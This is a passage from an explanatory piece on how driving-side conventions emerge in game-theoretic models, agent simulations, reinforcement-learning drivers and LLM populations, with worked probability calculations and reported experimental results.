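The side depends on chance because drivers see different samples and toss coins when their samples are tied. The smallest version of the model, with m = s = 2, can be worked out by hand. Suppose both drivers went left in the earlier of the last two meetings and right in the later one. The record contains two lefts and two rights, so the next two drivers toss coins, and the older meeting then drops out of the record.

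With probability 3/4, at least one of the new drivers goes right. The record then has at least three rights out of four, and without errors everyone goes right from then on. With probability 1/4, both go left, and the record becomes the mirror image of the one they started with. If x is the chance that the right eventually wins, then

x = 3/4 + (1/4)(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.8. The latest meeting counts for more because it stays on record longer, but the left still wins one time in five. Two populations with identical histories can therefore settle on different sides.

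### Why a settled side lasts

Once all four choices on record are to the left, a single error still leaves a left majority, so the next drivers go left. The error drops off the record after two meetings. The convention can switch to the right only if two errors in quick succession produce a tie.

When ε = 0.1, each driver takes the wrong side 5% of the time. Over the long run, the record is all left 40.39% of the time, all right 40.39% of the time, and mixed for the remaining 19%. The population keeps to one side for a while and then jumps to the other.

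A settled side lasts far longer when errors are rarer. The chapter also considers ε = 0.0001, where each driver errs with probability e = 0.00005. In that case, a population that began on the left still has a 99.3% chance of having only lefts on record after a million meetings.

The rate of switching explains this figure. Both drivers err in the same meeting with probability e², and the right then wins 80% of the time. One driver errs in each of two successive meetings with probability 4e², and the right then wins half the time. The total switching probability is therefore 2.8e² per meeting, or about one switch in every 140 million meetings. Because this probability depends on the square of e, switches become about a million times rarer when errors become a thousand times rarer.

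Larger samples protect a convention further. A driver who samples s meetings sees 2s choices, and won't consider the other side until at least s of them are errors. With s = 10, ten errors have to accumulate before the first of them drops out of the record.

### Why neither side wins in the long run

If errors are possible, the population eventually leaves any convention. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, explains that such a process has a single long-run distribution, which gives the fraction of time it spends in each state and doesn't depend on where it began. The driving game is symmetric between left and right, so this distribution is too, and in the long run the population spends equal time on each side. In the example with very rare errors, the two shares had evened out by a trillion meetings.

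Young found that in most coordination games, one equilibrium prevails almost all the time when errors are very rare. He called an equilibrium stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it doesn't shrink to zero as the error rate does. Left and right, however, are both stochastically stable because it takes the same number of errors to leave either one.

Even a small difference in payoffs would break the tie. Suppose a match on the right is worth 1.2, a match on the left is worth 1, and drivers can see the last 100 choices. A population that keeps left will start to switch after 46 errors, while one that keeps right will start to switch only after 55. If errors are rare, the nine extra errors are so unlikely that the population will spend nearly all its time on the right. In a simulation of learning cars, steering that turns slightly faster to one side could create such a difference.

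## Simulated populations that converge, split or keep switching

In adaptive play, drivers meet in random pairs and don't have to steer around one another. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2003) instead put 40 simulated cars on a road where a wrong choice causes a crash, to see how many would end up on the same side.

### Forty cars on a ring

The road is a ring of 100 zones with two lanes. Twenty cars drive clockwise and twenty anticlockwise. The cars take turns moving forward one zone, each choosing the lane on its own left or right. If another car is already there, both crash and leave the road, and two new cars enter at random places, so there are always 20 going each way.

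Before moving, a car looks 10 zones ahead and calculates a score:

score = w₁·a·(2S − 1) + w₂·b·(2O − 1) + w₃·c·(R − L) + w₄·g·h

It goes left if the score is positive and right otherwise. The variables are:

- **S**, the share of cars ahead going the same way that are on their left;
- **O**, the share of oncoming cars that are on their own left;
- **R** and **L**, which are 1 if a car is in the very next zone on the driver's right or left, and 0 if not;
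- **h**, the car's habit, which runs from −1 for the right to +1 for the left.

The letters a, b, c and g stand for the driver's sensitivities. Each car gets random values close to 1 when it enters the road and keeps them until it crashes. The four weights w are the same for every car. With a small probability, a car makes an error and does the opposite of what its score indicates.

Habit changes with every move:

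new h = old h ± 1/(K + n)

Here n is the number of moves the car has made, including this one. The sign is plus on the left and minus on the right, and h stops at its limits of −1 and +1. The constant K controls how much the earliest moves count. If K is 0, the first move changes h by 1 and takes it to the limit, while the second can change it by only 1/2. If K is 10, the first move changes h by 1/11, and a car needs about 18 moves on the same side to reach the limit.

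With a very small K, a car's first move therefore dominates its habit, much as the first avoided collision is supposed to for Andrejić and Vanchurin's cars. But Hodgson and Knudsen found that K made little difference to the outcome, and that habit helped slightly more when K was around 10. So in their model, at least, a convention doesn't depend on one decisive early experience.

A car's habit also becomes harder to reverse as it ages. With K at 10, a car that has made 500 moves on the left would need nearly 900 in a row on the right to bring h back to zero. The habit grows whether or not a move was good, so a car never learns from its mistakes in the usual sense, although a bad enough mistake removes it from the road.

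### Habit, error and 5,000 runs

Hodgson and Knudsen first searched for the values of w₁, w₂ and w₃ that worked best without habit. They then tried five habit weights and five error rates, with 200 runs for each combination and about 500 moves per car in each run. They measured convergence as the share of all moves that put a car on the more popular side, so it runs from 0.5 to 1.

| Error rate | No habit | Habit weight 0.5 | Habit weight 1 | Habit weight 2 |
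|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.966 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| 0.5% | 0.599 | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| 1% | 0.592 | 0.843 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| 2% | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.944 |

Without habit, the cars barely converged even when they made no errors, probably because drivers saw so little of the traffic. With 40 cars on 100 zones, there are on average four cars within 10 zones, two going each way, so what a driver sees can change completely when one car passes. Habit adds a memory of many earlier moves. In longer runs with a view of 10 zones, it raised convergence from 0.56 to 0.88. When drivers could see 30 zones or more, convergence was already about 0.98 without habit, and adding habit made no significant difference.

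The convergence score cannot distinguish a population that kept left for half the run and right for the other half from one that stayed evenly split, because both score 0.5. Hodgson and Knudsen also measured how often all 40 cars were on the same side, which helps to separate these cases. Without habit or error, this happened 36.3% of the time. If the majority had never switched sides in any population, the average convergence would have been at least 0.363 + 0.637/2, or about 0.68. It was 0.638, so the majority must have switched sides in some populations.

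With a habit weight of 1 and no error, the cars were unanimous 92% of the time. An error rate of 2% cut this to 31%, but this drop overstates the harm errors did. Even if all 40 cars intended to keep left, the chance that none was on the wrong side by mistake would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

Errors also cause crashes. At a habit weight of 1, about 54 cars crashed per run with no errors, and about 730 with an error rate of 2%. The cars that replace them start with no habit and may be poorly suited to the traffic, so they can cause more crashes. Hodgson and Knudsen report that this feedback can destroy an established convention.

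A separate experiment measured the importance of habit using 30 random settings of the other three weights. Each setting was tested with four habit weights and three error rates, which gave 360 averages of 100 runs each. Habit alone explained 62% of the variation in convergence, and adding the error rate and the other weights raised this only to 65%. Those percentages depend on the ranges tested. The habit weight went from 0 to 1.5 while the error rate never exceeded 2%, and a wider range of error rates would probably have explained more of the variation.

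### Eighteen cars on the other side

One run ended in a permanent split, with 18 cars favouring one side and 22 the other. The weight on oncoming traffic was high, the habit weight was only 0.1 and there were no errors. The 18 cars were agile enough to swerve whenever they met oncoming traffic, and no car crashed after the first few moves. Since new cars enter only after a crash, the mix of drivers could no longer change.

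Convergence in this run was 0.664, so on average about 27 cars were on the more popular side, although only 22 favoured it. The minority probably spent some time on that side while dodging.

This model removes drivers who don't fit in through crashes, so careful driving preserved the disagreement. A few driving errors might have ended it. Andrejić and Vanchurin's 50 cars also avoid each other well, but they adjust their weights at every step, so their driving can change without a crash.

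### Learning from a series of strangers

Agents can also learn which side to take from the payoffs of their own meetings. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau studied populations in which each agent learns from repeated meetings with different partners. This is harder than learning with one partner, because the side that worked with the last driver may fail with the next.

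The two researchers and a colleague later used the same approach with 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008). Each agent received 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The agents stay in place, and their positions determine only whom they can meet. At the largest setting, any agent can meet any other.

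Mukherjee and colleagues counted a convention as established once the average payoff reached 3.5, which corresponds to a match in 90% of meetings. Random choices earn 1.5 on average. The test is strict because the agents try a random side 10% of the time. Even if they all preferred the same side, each would take it in 95% of meetings, so they would match in 90.5% and earn about 3.53.

| Learning method | How an agent chooses | Rounds to a convention |
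|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates the payoff from each side and usually takes the better one | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Shifts its probabilities gradually, faster when it is doing badly | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Counts what past partners did and takes the best reply | About 50,000 |

All three methods produced a convention, but the slowest took about 500 times as long as the fastest. Mukherjee and colleagues tried essentially one setting of each method, so the ranking might change with other settings.

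Fast learners also helped slow ones. A mixture of Q-learners and fictitious players needed about 500 rounds to converge, a hundredth of the number that fictitious players needed on their own. The Q-learners presumably settled first, which gave the fictitious players steady behavior to learn from.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the effect of fixed agents, which never learn. Replacing one of the 225 agents with one that always kept right did not make a convention form faster. Two or three such agents sped it up, and four sped it up further. When one fixed agent kept left and another kept right, the learners still all settled on the same side in every run, left about as often as right. In one run, a learner next to the fixed left-keeper learned to keep right. That learner could meet only its four nearest neighbours, and the other three were learners too.

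### Neighbours agree sooner

Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents reached a convention soonest when they could meet only their four nearest neighbours. The researchers had expected that limiting agents to nearby partners might produce patches with opposite rules, which would delay agreement. They explain the result by noting that such an agent meets the same few partners repeatedly, so each partner has more influence on it and it has fewer different behaviours to match. In populations that mixed three learning methods, neighbourhood size made no visible difference.

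Maps of the individual agents show one side taking over the whole grid. They are better evidence that the patches disappeared than the average payoff, which can exceed the 3.5 that counts as a convention even while patches remain. Suppose the grid is divided into two bands, one keeping left and the other keeping right. The edges of the grid wrap around, so the bands share two borders of 15 pairs each. Only 30 of the 450 neighbouring pairs would be mismatched, and agents that never experimented would earn about 3.67 on average.

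Patches don't last on the grid, probably because agents at their corners switch easily. An agent beside a straight border has three neighbours who follow its own rule and one who doesn't, so it matches in three meetings out of four and has no reason to switch. An agent at the corner of a rectangular patch has two neighbours of each kind, so chance can decide which rule it follows. If it switches, the agents next to it become the new corners. A patch can therefore shrink from its corners, while occasional random choices bend straight borders and create new corners.

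### Where patches last

Patches can last longer on other networks. In *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence*, Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011) compared ring-like networks of 100 agents, where everyone has the same number of partners, with scale-free networks of the same size, where a few agents have many partners and most have few. On the ring-like networks, patches slowed agreement but eventually dissolved. About 99% of the scale-free networks hadn't reached full agreement after a million time steps.

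Villatoro and colleagues traced the problem to small structures that reinforce their own rule. One example is an agent with four partners, three of whom meet nobody else. Those three do best by copying the agent, so it matches its partner in three meetings out of four whatever the rest of the population does. The ratio is the same on a straight border, but this group has no corner where it can start to wear away. A village at the end of a single road has a similar structure.

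Such structures appeared in 74% of the scale-free networks generated. If both percentages describe the same networks, about a quarter failed to agree for some other reason. The first 90% of agents agreed fairly quickly, and most of the delay was in the last 10%. Many earlier studies counted 90% agreement as a convention, so they would have missed the problem.

Letting agents watch others helped dissolve patches, and watching random strangers worked better than watching neighbours because it showed agents on a border which rule was more common elsewhere. The researchers also let agents replace partners with whom they repeatedly failed to coordinate. On scale-free networks, this could split the population into groups that no longer met, which ended the failed meetings without producing a shared rule.

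Separation can have the same effect from the start. *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, a 2007 workshop paper by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, cites an earlier finding that two populations that rarely meet can develop different norms. Suppose drivers in one country keep left, and a share c of their meetings are with drivers from a neighbouring country who keep right. Keeping left succeeds in 1 − c of their meetings and keeping right in c. As long as c is below one half, no driver gains by switching alone, even though everyone would have fewer failures if both countries used the same rule. Learners that experiment or have short memories may switch at lower values of c.

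### Driving sides in real countries

Young uses the history of driving sides in Europe to illustrate how precedents build up into conventions and how one convention displaces another. Often, drivers in a place first come to expect one side, and the law adopts it later.

Differences between places become a problem when people have to cross the border often. In Young's example, the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria had different railway gauges until late in the twentieth century, so trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical changeover. Drivers can adapt more easily, by following the local rule when they cross a border. That requires a habit tied to place, which Andrejić and Vanchurin's cars could not easily form because none of their four inputs gave their location.

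A government can also move every driver to the other side at once. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when it switched to the right in one day and joined its neighbours. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (Gautheron, 2025) describes a competition between local and global coordination that depends on whether people coordinate through their social network or through factors outside it. A law on driving sides is such a factor, and neither the ring nor the grid simulation had one.

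The 50 cars were probably less likely to form lasting local patches than agents with fixed neighbours, because each car keeps its habit as it moves across the plane.

### Whether the switching ever stops

Brooks, Iba and Sen (2011), in *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, proved that one kind of learning population must end up entirely on the left or entirely on the right. Each agent goes right with probability p. Two random agents meet and each picks a side. Each then becomes more likely to repeat its choice if they matched, and less likely if they didn't. In the simplest version, p changes by a fixed amount x after each meeting and stays between 0 and 1.

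In this version, every agent moves x towards whatever its partner just did. In a mismatch, one agent's p rises by x and the other's falls by x, so the population's average stays the same unless one of them is already at a limit. Only matches change the average. In a population of n agents whose average probability of going right is p̄, the expected change per meeting is

(2x/n)·[p̄² − (1 − p̄)²] = (2x/n)·(2p̄ − 1)

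The more common side therefore becomes more common on average. With 100 agents and x = 0.01, a small lead doubles in about 1,700 meetings, or 35 per agent. A population that starts at 51% needs about 10,000 meetings to become unanimous, or somewhat more once agents start reaching the limits of 0 and 1.

The proof depends on agents at those limits making no errors. If everyone has p = 0, every meeting is a match on the left and nothing can change. From any mixed population, some possible series of meetings leads to one of the two unanimous states, so the population eventually reaches one and stays there. In adaptive play and on Hodgson and Knudsen's ring, errors continue forever, so a population can leave even a unanimous convention.

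The guarantee doesn't limit how long a split can last. Brooks and colleagues also tested a rule in which the size of the change depends on the agent's current bias. In a typical run, most agents moved close to one limit or the other, and the average hardly changed for long periods before shifting sharply. Anyone who stopped the simulation during one of those periods could easily think the split was permanent.

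The average also leaves out how strong agents' habits are. Suppose 20 of 100 agents go right 90% of the time and the other 80 go right 40% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as if everyone tossed a coin. Brooks and colleagues found that pitting a small group with a strong bias against a large group with a weak one could change both the odds of each side winning and the time it took.

### Language models that agree on a name

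Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had large language models play a similar game about shared names instead of driving. In each round, two agents each pick a letter from a list and gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five meetings but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a population.

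With all four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on the same letter, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 also agreed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

The version with only two letters, Q and M, is the closest to left and right. In their first meeting, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with a coin toss. Those that succeeded repeated the letter in their next meeting 99.4% of the time, and those that failed switched 97.3% of the time. But one success did not create a lasting habit. Agents that succeeded with M and then met a partner who chose Q switched to Q 84% of the time.

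Copying the last partner would not produce a convention by itself. After a failure, the two agents would trade letters, so the number of agents using each letter would stay the same. The balance shifted once agents had two meetings to consider, because the model favored M. An agent that had chosen M and seen Q, then chosen Q and seen M, picked M 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, it picked Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, 56% of choices were M, and M usually became the convention.

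A population can favour one option even when its members start with no preference. Cars that start out neutral have less scope for this kind of bias, because the two options are mirror images for them but not for a language model.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held its convention by adding agents that always used one letter to populations in which every agent remembered only the other. Most of these populations had 24 agents, but those based on Llama 3 had 48.

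The share of committed agents needed to overturn the weaker convention varied widely between models. With Llama 3, one agent in 48 (2%) was enough, while with Llama 2 it could take 67%. Populations based on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of about 25% in experiments with people. For most of the models, they counted only changes that happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded with more time.

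These percentages don't carry over to driving, but a short calculation shows how a minority can win when left and right are equally good. Suppose that everyone keeps left, and that a share c of drivers then commit to the right. Every other driver follows the majority of their last five partners. If r is the share of all drivers now going right, it settles where

r = c + (1 − c)·f(r)

and f(r) is the chance that at least three of five random partners go right.

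With 10% of drivers committed to the right, the share keeping right, r, settles at about 11%, because hardly any other drivers find that three of their last five partners kept right. With 20% committed, about 6% of the others soon see a majority for the right and switch. This makes such majorities more common, so more drivers switch, until everyone keeps right. The tipping point in a large population is about 16.5%. If drivers remember their last 25 partners, chance majorities are rarer and the tipping point rises to about 31%.

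The four fixed agents on Mukherjee and colleagues' grid made up less than 2% of the population, far below either figure. They could help a convention form faster because the agents around them had not yet settled on a side.

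## Side conventions in deep reinforcement learning

Most of the simulated drivers in the last two sections only had to pick left or right. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns from rewards how to move at every step, and a side rule has to emerge from ordinary driving decisions. Such rules do emerge, although the designers of many recent driving systems use a map that already specifies which side to drive on.

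### Ten agents on a grid

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave the clearest demonstration, in an experiment they first released in 2018. Ten agents start at random edges of a grid and have to reach goals. At each step, an agent moves in one of the four compass directions or stands still. It observes its goal's position relative to its own, but detects other agents only when they are nearby. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −0.1 for hitting a wall and −5 for hitting another agent. After reaching a goal, it gets a new one.

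Each group trained for 800,000 episodes. Lerer and Peysakhovich raised the collision penalty gradually over the first 400,000 because agents that faced the full penalty from the start could get stuck never moving.

Of 20 groups trained separately, some learned to drive on the left and others on the right. This shows that either convention can emerge from the game, but not that the two are equally likely. Even if each group had an 80% chance of settling on the left, 20 groups would include both conventions about 99% of the time.

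Lerer and Peysakhovich then placed an agent from one group among nine agents from another. It scored lower when the two groups kept to different sides, even though it could drive as well as the other nine. Its high score in its own group did not predict this drop. It could not adapt because these agents stop learning when training ends, unlike the 50 cars, which never stop learning.

### Why 20 observations were enough

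Their remedy is to record a few examples of what the group's members do, and to use them while the newcomer trains in simulation. The newcomer and its training partners each try to maximise

reward from driving + λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the agent's records)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the recorded action a in the recorded situation s. The imitation weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

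With only twenty records, two for each of the ten agents, the newcomer earned nearly as much reward as agents that had trained together. An agent that only imitated the same records drove badly.

Self-play already produces competent drivers, so agents need the records only to learn which of two rules the group follows. If each of 20 independent records has a 70% chance of fitting the group's rule and otherwise fits the opposite rule, the majority will indicate the correct rule about 95% of the time.

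An agent that learns only by imitation has to learn the proper move for every situation from examples. Even if it noticed only which of the eight cells around it were occupied and which of four directions its goal lay in, it could face 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 situations. Twenty records would cover at most 2% of them.

The agents also reinforce one another during training. Two records can shift each agent only slightly, but they shift all ten towards the same rule, and a small majority for that rule makes it more rewarding for everyone. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a related result for a simpler procedure in which two players take turns choosing the best reply to each other. It applies to games where following a rule is more rewarding the more closely the partner follows it. In these games, players who start with the observed actions still reach the observed rule if they would have reached it anyway,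 and some who would have ended up elsewhere can reach it too.

A permanent imitation term can also create a false convention. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's examples, five agents choose A or B, and each earns the number of others who made the same choice. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and the group stays divided. Reducing the imitation term's weight, λ, to zero during training avoids this, though Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the weight fixed and saw no such problem.

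Later driving research uses human data in a similar way. *SPACeR* (2025) trains agents by self-play with an extra reward from a large model of human driving, because agents that only maximise their own reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that the imitation in an earlier method of this kind discourages agents from exploring beyond the recorded driving. That could be a serious drawback in rare emergencies, but a newcomer choosing which side to drive on needs to do what local drivers do.

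### Sensor noise and traffic density

Pal and colleagues studied what makes agents keep to lanes at all. Their simulated cars cross a four-way intersection. At the start of a trip, one network chooses a curve to follow, defined by its deviation from the centre line of the road, and another then controls the speed. Each car has a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest object along a fan of rays up to 50 metres long. To imitate poor perception, Pal and colleagues blanked a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the rays at every time step.

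Cars kept to lanes more consistently with 25% or 50% of the sensor rays missing than with perfect sensors. With 75% missing, training converged poorly. Each car could use its last five readings, so a ray had to fail five times in a row to leave a complete gap. If failures are independent, this happens to about 0.1% of rays when 25% are missing at each reading, 3% when 50% are missing and 24% when 75% are missing. That may be why the cars coped with the two lower noise levels but not the highest.

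This result fits the earlier point that a car has little need for a shared rule if it can detect which side an oncoming car is on. When sensors are less reliable, it helps to know in advance which side the other car will take. The design of the simulation probably strengthened this effect, because once a car had chosen its curve, it could brake but not steer around other cars.

Traffic density also affected how the cars drove. With few cars, they treated the intersection as a roundabout, but with more, they kept to one side of the road. In a test with perfect sensors, eight cars formed two separate lanes, both on the right, so lanes can form without sensor noise if there is enough traffic.

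Pal and colleagues don't report whether the side varied between training runs, but we expect it did, because their reward favours neither side. Within a run, agreement is easier to reach than on Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid, because all the cars share the same networks and so in effect learn a single habit.

The same cars also sorted themselves by speed on a one-way highway, with faster cars on the right. Drivers in countries that keep right usually leave the left lane for faster traffic instead.

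### Rewarding one side

A designer who needs robots to use a particular side can build that requirement into the reward, as Chen, Everett and colleagues showed in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They started from an earlier method that rewards robots only for reaching their goals quickly and safely. With that method, two identical robots swapping places passed each other on the right, even when their starting positions were slightly offset. A larger offset made them switch sides to take a shorter path. Two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left, so the network hadn't learned to use one side consistently.

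Chen and colleagues attribute such preferences largely to the network's starting weights and its random training cases. Much the same two factors may explain the habits of the 50 cars, but nobody measured how much each contributes in either case.

Chen and colleagues added a small penalty to teach robots to keep right. A robot receives it when an oncoming robot is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right, where the other robot would be if they were about to pass on the left. Similar penalties cover crossing and overtaking. Mirroring these penalties teaches robots to keep left.

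A network that has settled on one side rarely discovers the other by trial and error, because a single path can take a few hundred steps. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced some paths in the training data with their mirror images. A two-robot network trained this way learned the intended side within 700 episodes, while networks trained without the mirrored paths could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000.

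They then tested networks on random meetings and the mirror image of each one, so that the tests favoured neither side. The table shows, for two robots, the share of paths that followed the left-hand rule, then the share that followed the right-hand rule.

| Method | Passing head-on | Overtaking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal avoidance, no learning | 45 / 55 | 50 / 50 | 0.46 s |
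| Learning, no side penalty | 10 / 90 | 63 / 37 | 0.27 s |
| Learning, left-hand penalty | 98 / 2 | 86 / 14 | 0.30 s |
| Learning, right-hand penalty | 2 / 98 | 17 / 83 | 0.31 s |

Robots trained without a side penalty strongly favoured one side when passing head-on but tended to follow the opposite rule when overtaking, so a preference that emerges from training need not resemble a complete human traffic rule. With the penalties, the robots followed a consistent rule, and their trips took only 0.03 or 0.04 seconds longer. They followed it less often in groups of four, where robots trained on the left-hand rule kept to it in 83% of head-on passes and those trained on the right-hand rule in 88%.

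Chen and colleagues also put the right-hand version on a robot that drove through a busy university building at walking speed. A safety driver followed it on ten trips and never had to intervene.

### When the map supplies the side

Self-play driving experiments have since grown much larger. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained one network on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving with no human driving data. Each simulated world held up to 150 vehicles, all controlled by that network.

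The network's inputs include points along the lanes on the map, and its reward favours driving in the centre of a lane and in line with it, so it didn't have to learn a side rule of its own. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reflected the training maps at random, which turns a right-hand road system into a left-hand one. A car that always kept right would have been on the wrong side of many of these roads, so the network had to learn to take the side from the map. It later performed well on a benchmark with recorded traffic from both left-hand and right-hand roads.

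Drivers need this kind of place-dependent habit at a border, and the 50 cars could not easily form one. The reward appears to maintain the habit. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave each car different reward weights, and a few cars with unusual weights would drive against the traffic.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, took a similar approach with a map of Tartu, Estonia, and published the reward formulas. If α is the angle between a car and its lane, and C is the weight on alignment, then at every step the car receives

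C × [min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − |α|/90°)]

At each step, a car that follows its lane exactly gets a reward of 0.0025C, and one that drives directly against it loses about 1.0025C. With C at its maximum of 0.025 and ten steps per second, a car loses about 0.25 for each second it drives the wrong way, as much as it gets for reaching a waypoint. The waypoints lie on legal routes, and 90% of the cars start out moving in the direction of their lane.

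A side rule could perhaps emerge at this scale without such help. To test this, researchers would need to remove lane directions from the map, reward, routes and starting positions, then check whether several training runs settle on different sides.

### How far learned driving departs from the law

Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no reward for giving way at stop lines, which let them see whether the legal rule would emerge. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, although the law required the other car to do so.

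The main-road car gave way in 37 of the 63 encounters. If a coin toss had decided each one, it would have given way in about 31 or 32, and chance would typically shift that number by about four, so the result doesn't show that the cars had learned the reverse of the law. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the cars evidently used something else, such as speed or position, to decide who went first.

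Pal and colleagues found more regular behaviour with a different cue, arrival order. The first car to reach the intersection left it first about 85% of the time, also without a specific reward for doing so. This rule keeps waiting times down, so cars have a reason to learn it even without road markings.

Sisask and colleagues' cars also behaved inconsistently toward pedestrians. They stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the cars stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%.

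The cars keep to the right because the reward favors it, but they may leave their lane to avoid a larger penalty. In the simulation, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and it doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. Some cars went around the line by moving into the oncoming lane, which accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. With the weights used in the tests, the penalty is 1 for crossing the line and about 0.25 per second for driving against the lane. A detour of less than four seconds therefore brings a smaller penalty, if we ignore the other rewards and the danger of a collision.

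These networks had about a tenth as many parameters as the one Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, which ran very few red lights. Sisask and colleagues believe the two reward schemes treated traffic lights in much the same way, so scale or some other difference in training may have prevented the shortcut.

### From Boston to Singapore

Drivers keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate recorded drivers in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, where it reached its goal on 42% of trips.

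In a test in the opposite direction, a car trained in Singapore drifted to its left on a Boston road and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars had collided and none had reached its goal. All four used the same network, so they shared a habit of moving left, which would have helped them pass each other on an open plane. But these cars started in right-hand lanes, so a car that moved left entered a lane where another car might be approaching.

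The change in driving side was only part of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues tested the network trained on Singapore roads in Boston, 63% of trips failed, but only about 11% involved a collision between vehicles. Cars also left the road or ran out of time, so unfamiliar road layouts must have caused many of the failures.

They then trained the Boston network by self-play on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of local drivers. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version they tested, despite a penalty for departing too far from its original driving. Extra self-play in Boston helped much less.

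The reward depended only on whether a car reached its goal, collided or left the road. It had no term for lanes, but the cars' starting points and goals came from Singapore's lanes, which already have a direction. On Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid, either side would have worked, so a newcomer needed to see which one the residents used. In Singapore, the map showed which side to use. Wang and colleagues note that the map can't supply every local custom, and that differences in driving culture remain hard to learn from road layouts.

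### Strangers who may swap left and right

Suppose two companies train cars separately, with no map, no recordings and no chance to agree on which side to drive on. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, developed a training method for such problems. It looks for symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game that leave its payoffs unchanged. During training, each agent plays with a partner whose labels the program has shuffled at random, so the agent can't succeed by relying on an arbitrary choice it shares with its own copy.

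In the two-car game, the symmetry swaps left and right. Suppose a car steers left with probability p. Half the time it meets an ordinary copy of itself, and they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The other half of the time the copy's left and right are swapped, and they match with probability 2p(1 − p). The average is

½ × [p² + (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)] = ½ × [p + (1 − p)]² = ½

The result doesn't depend on p. Always steering left, always steering right and tossing a coin all match half the time.

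Other-Play can do better when the options aren't all alike. In an example by Hu and colleagues, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If both strangers pick at random among the nine, they average 0.11 because they rarely match. If they choose the tenth, they get 0.9 because both can identify it. Neither left nor right stands out in this way.

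Two cars that are slightly out of line can still use the earlier rule of turning away from the side the other car is on. Swapping a driver's left and right reverses both the side where that driver sees the other car and the direction the driver turns, so the rule still works. A car trained with Other-Play could therefore learn it.

Hu and colleagues tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Networks from ordinary self-play scored about 24 with the partners they trained with, but only 2.5 with networks from other training runs. With Other-Play, the score with unfamiliar partners rose to 15.3. In Hanabi, the colours of the cards can be swapped without changing the game, and players can still coordinate through other features, such as the numbers on the cards.

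Other-Play assumes that two agents meeting for the first time have prepared in the same way. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid conventions fail to coordinate with partners that use them. In a country where everyone keeps left, a driver who picks a side at random will be wrong half the time. To do better, the driver needs to watch other drivers or have a cue such as a road sign.

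### Partners whose convention is unknown

*ConventionPlay* trains an agent to find out which convention its partner follows while they interact. Sriraman and colleagues first train partners that each follow one fixed convention, then partners that can adapt, but only to some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both kinds, so it has to work out whether a partner can change and, if so, to which conventions.

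Sriraman and colleagues mention driving on the right as an example of a convention but don't test it. Their closest test is a game in which two agents try to choose the same action in each of 20 rounds. In one version, all matches earn the same reward. With fixed partners, their agents scored about 95% of the maximum, roughly what an agent would get by failing once and then copying its partner. Four of the seven competing methods did equally well, and the other three scored just under 70%. With adaptable partners, their agents scored about 86%, and the best competing method scored 72%.

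A likely reason for the difference is that two adaptable agents, like two learning drivers, can switch at the same time and still fail to coordinate. One of them has to keep its choice long enough for the other to follow.

When some conventions give higher rewards than others, the method's agents try for a better convention before accepting their partner's. With a fixed partner that used the worst convention, they kept trying for three to six rounds before accepting it, compared with one to three for most other methods. This lowered their scores with fixed partners by up to 5% but raised their scores with adaptive partners by 10% to 50%.

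Left and right give equal rewards, so a driver gains nothing by trying to get a partner who already keeps to one side to switch. Experimenting in a head-on meeting is also much more dangerous than losing a round of a matching game. A driver new to a place would do better to watch other cars pass each other before meeting one.

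## Evidence from people on foot

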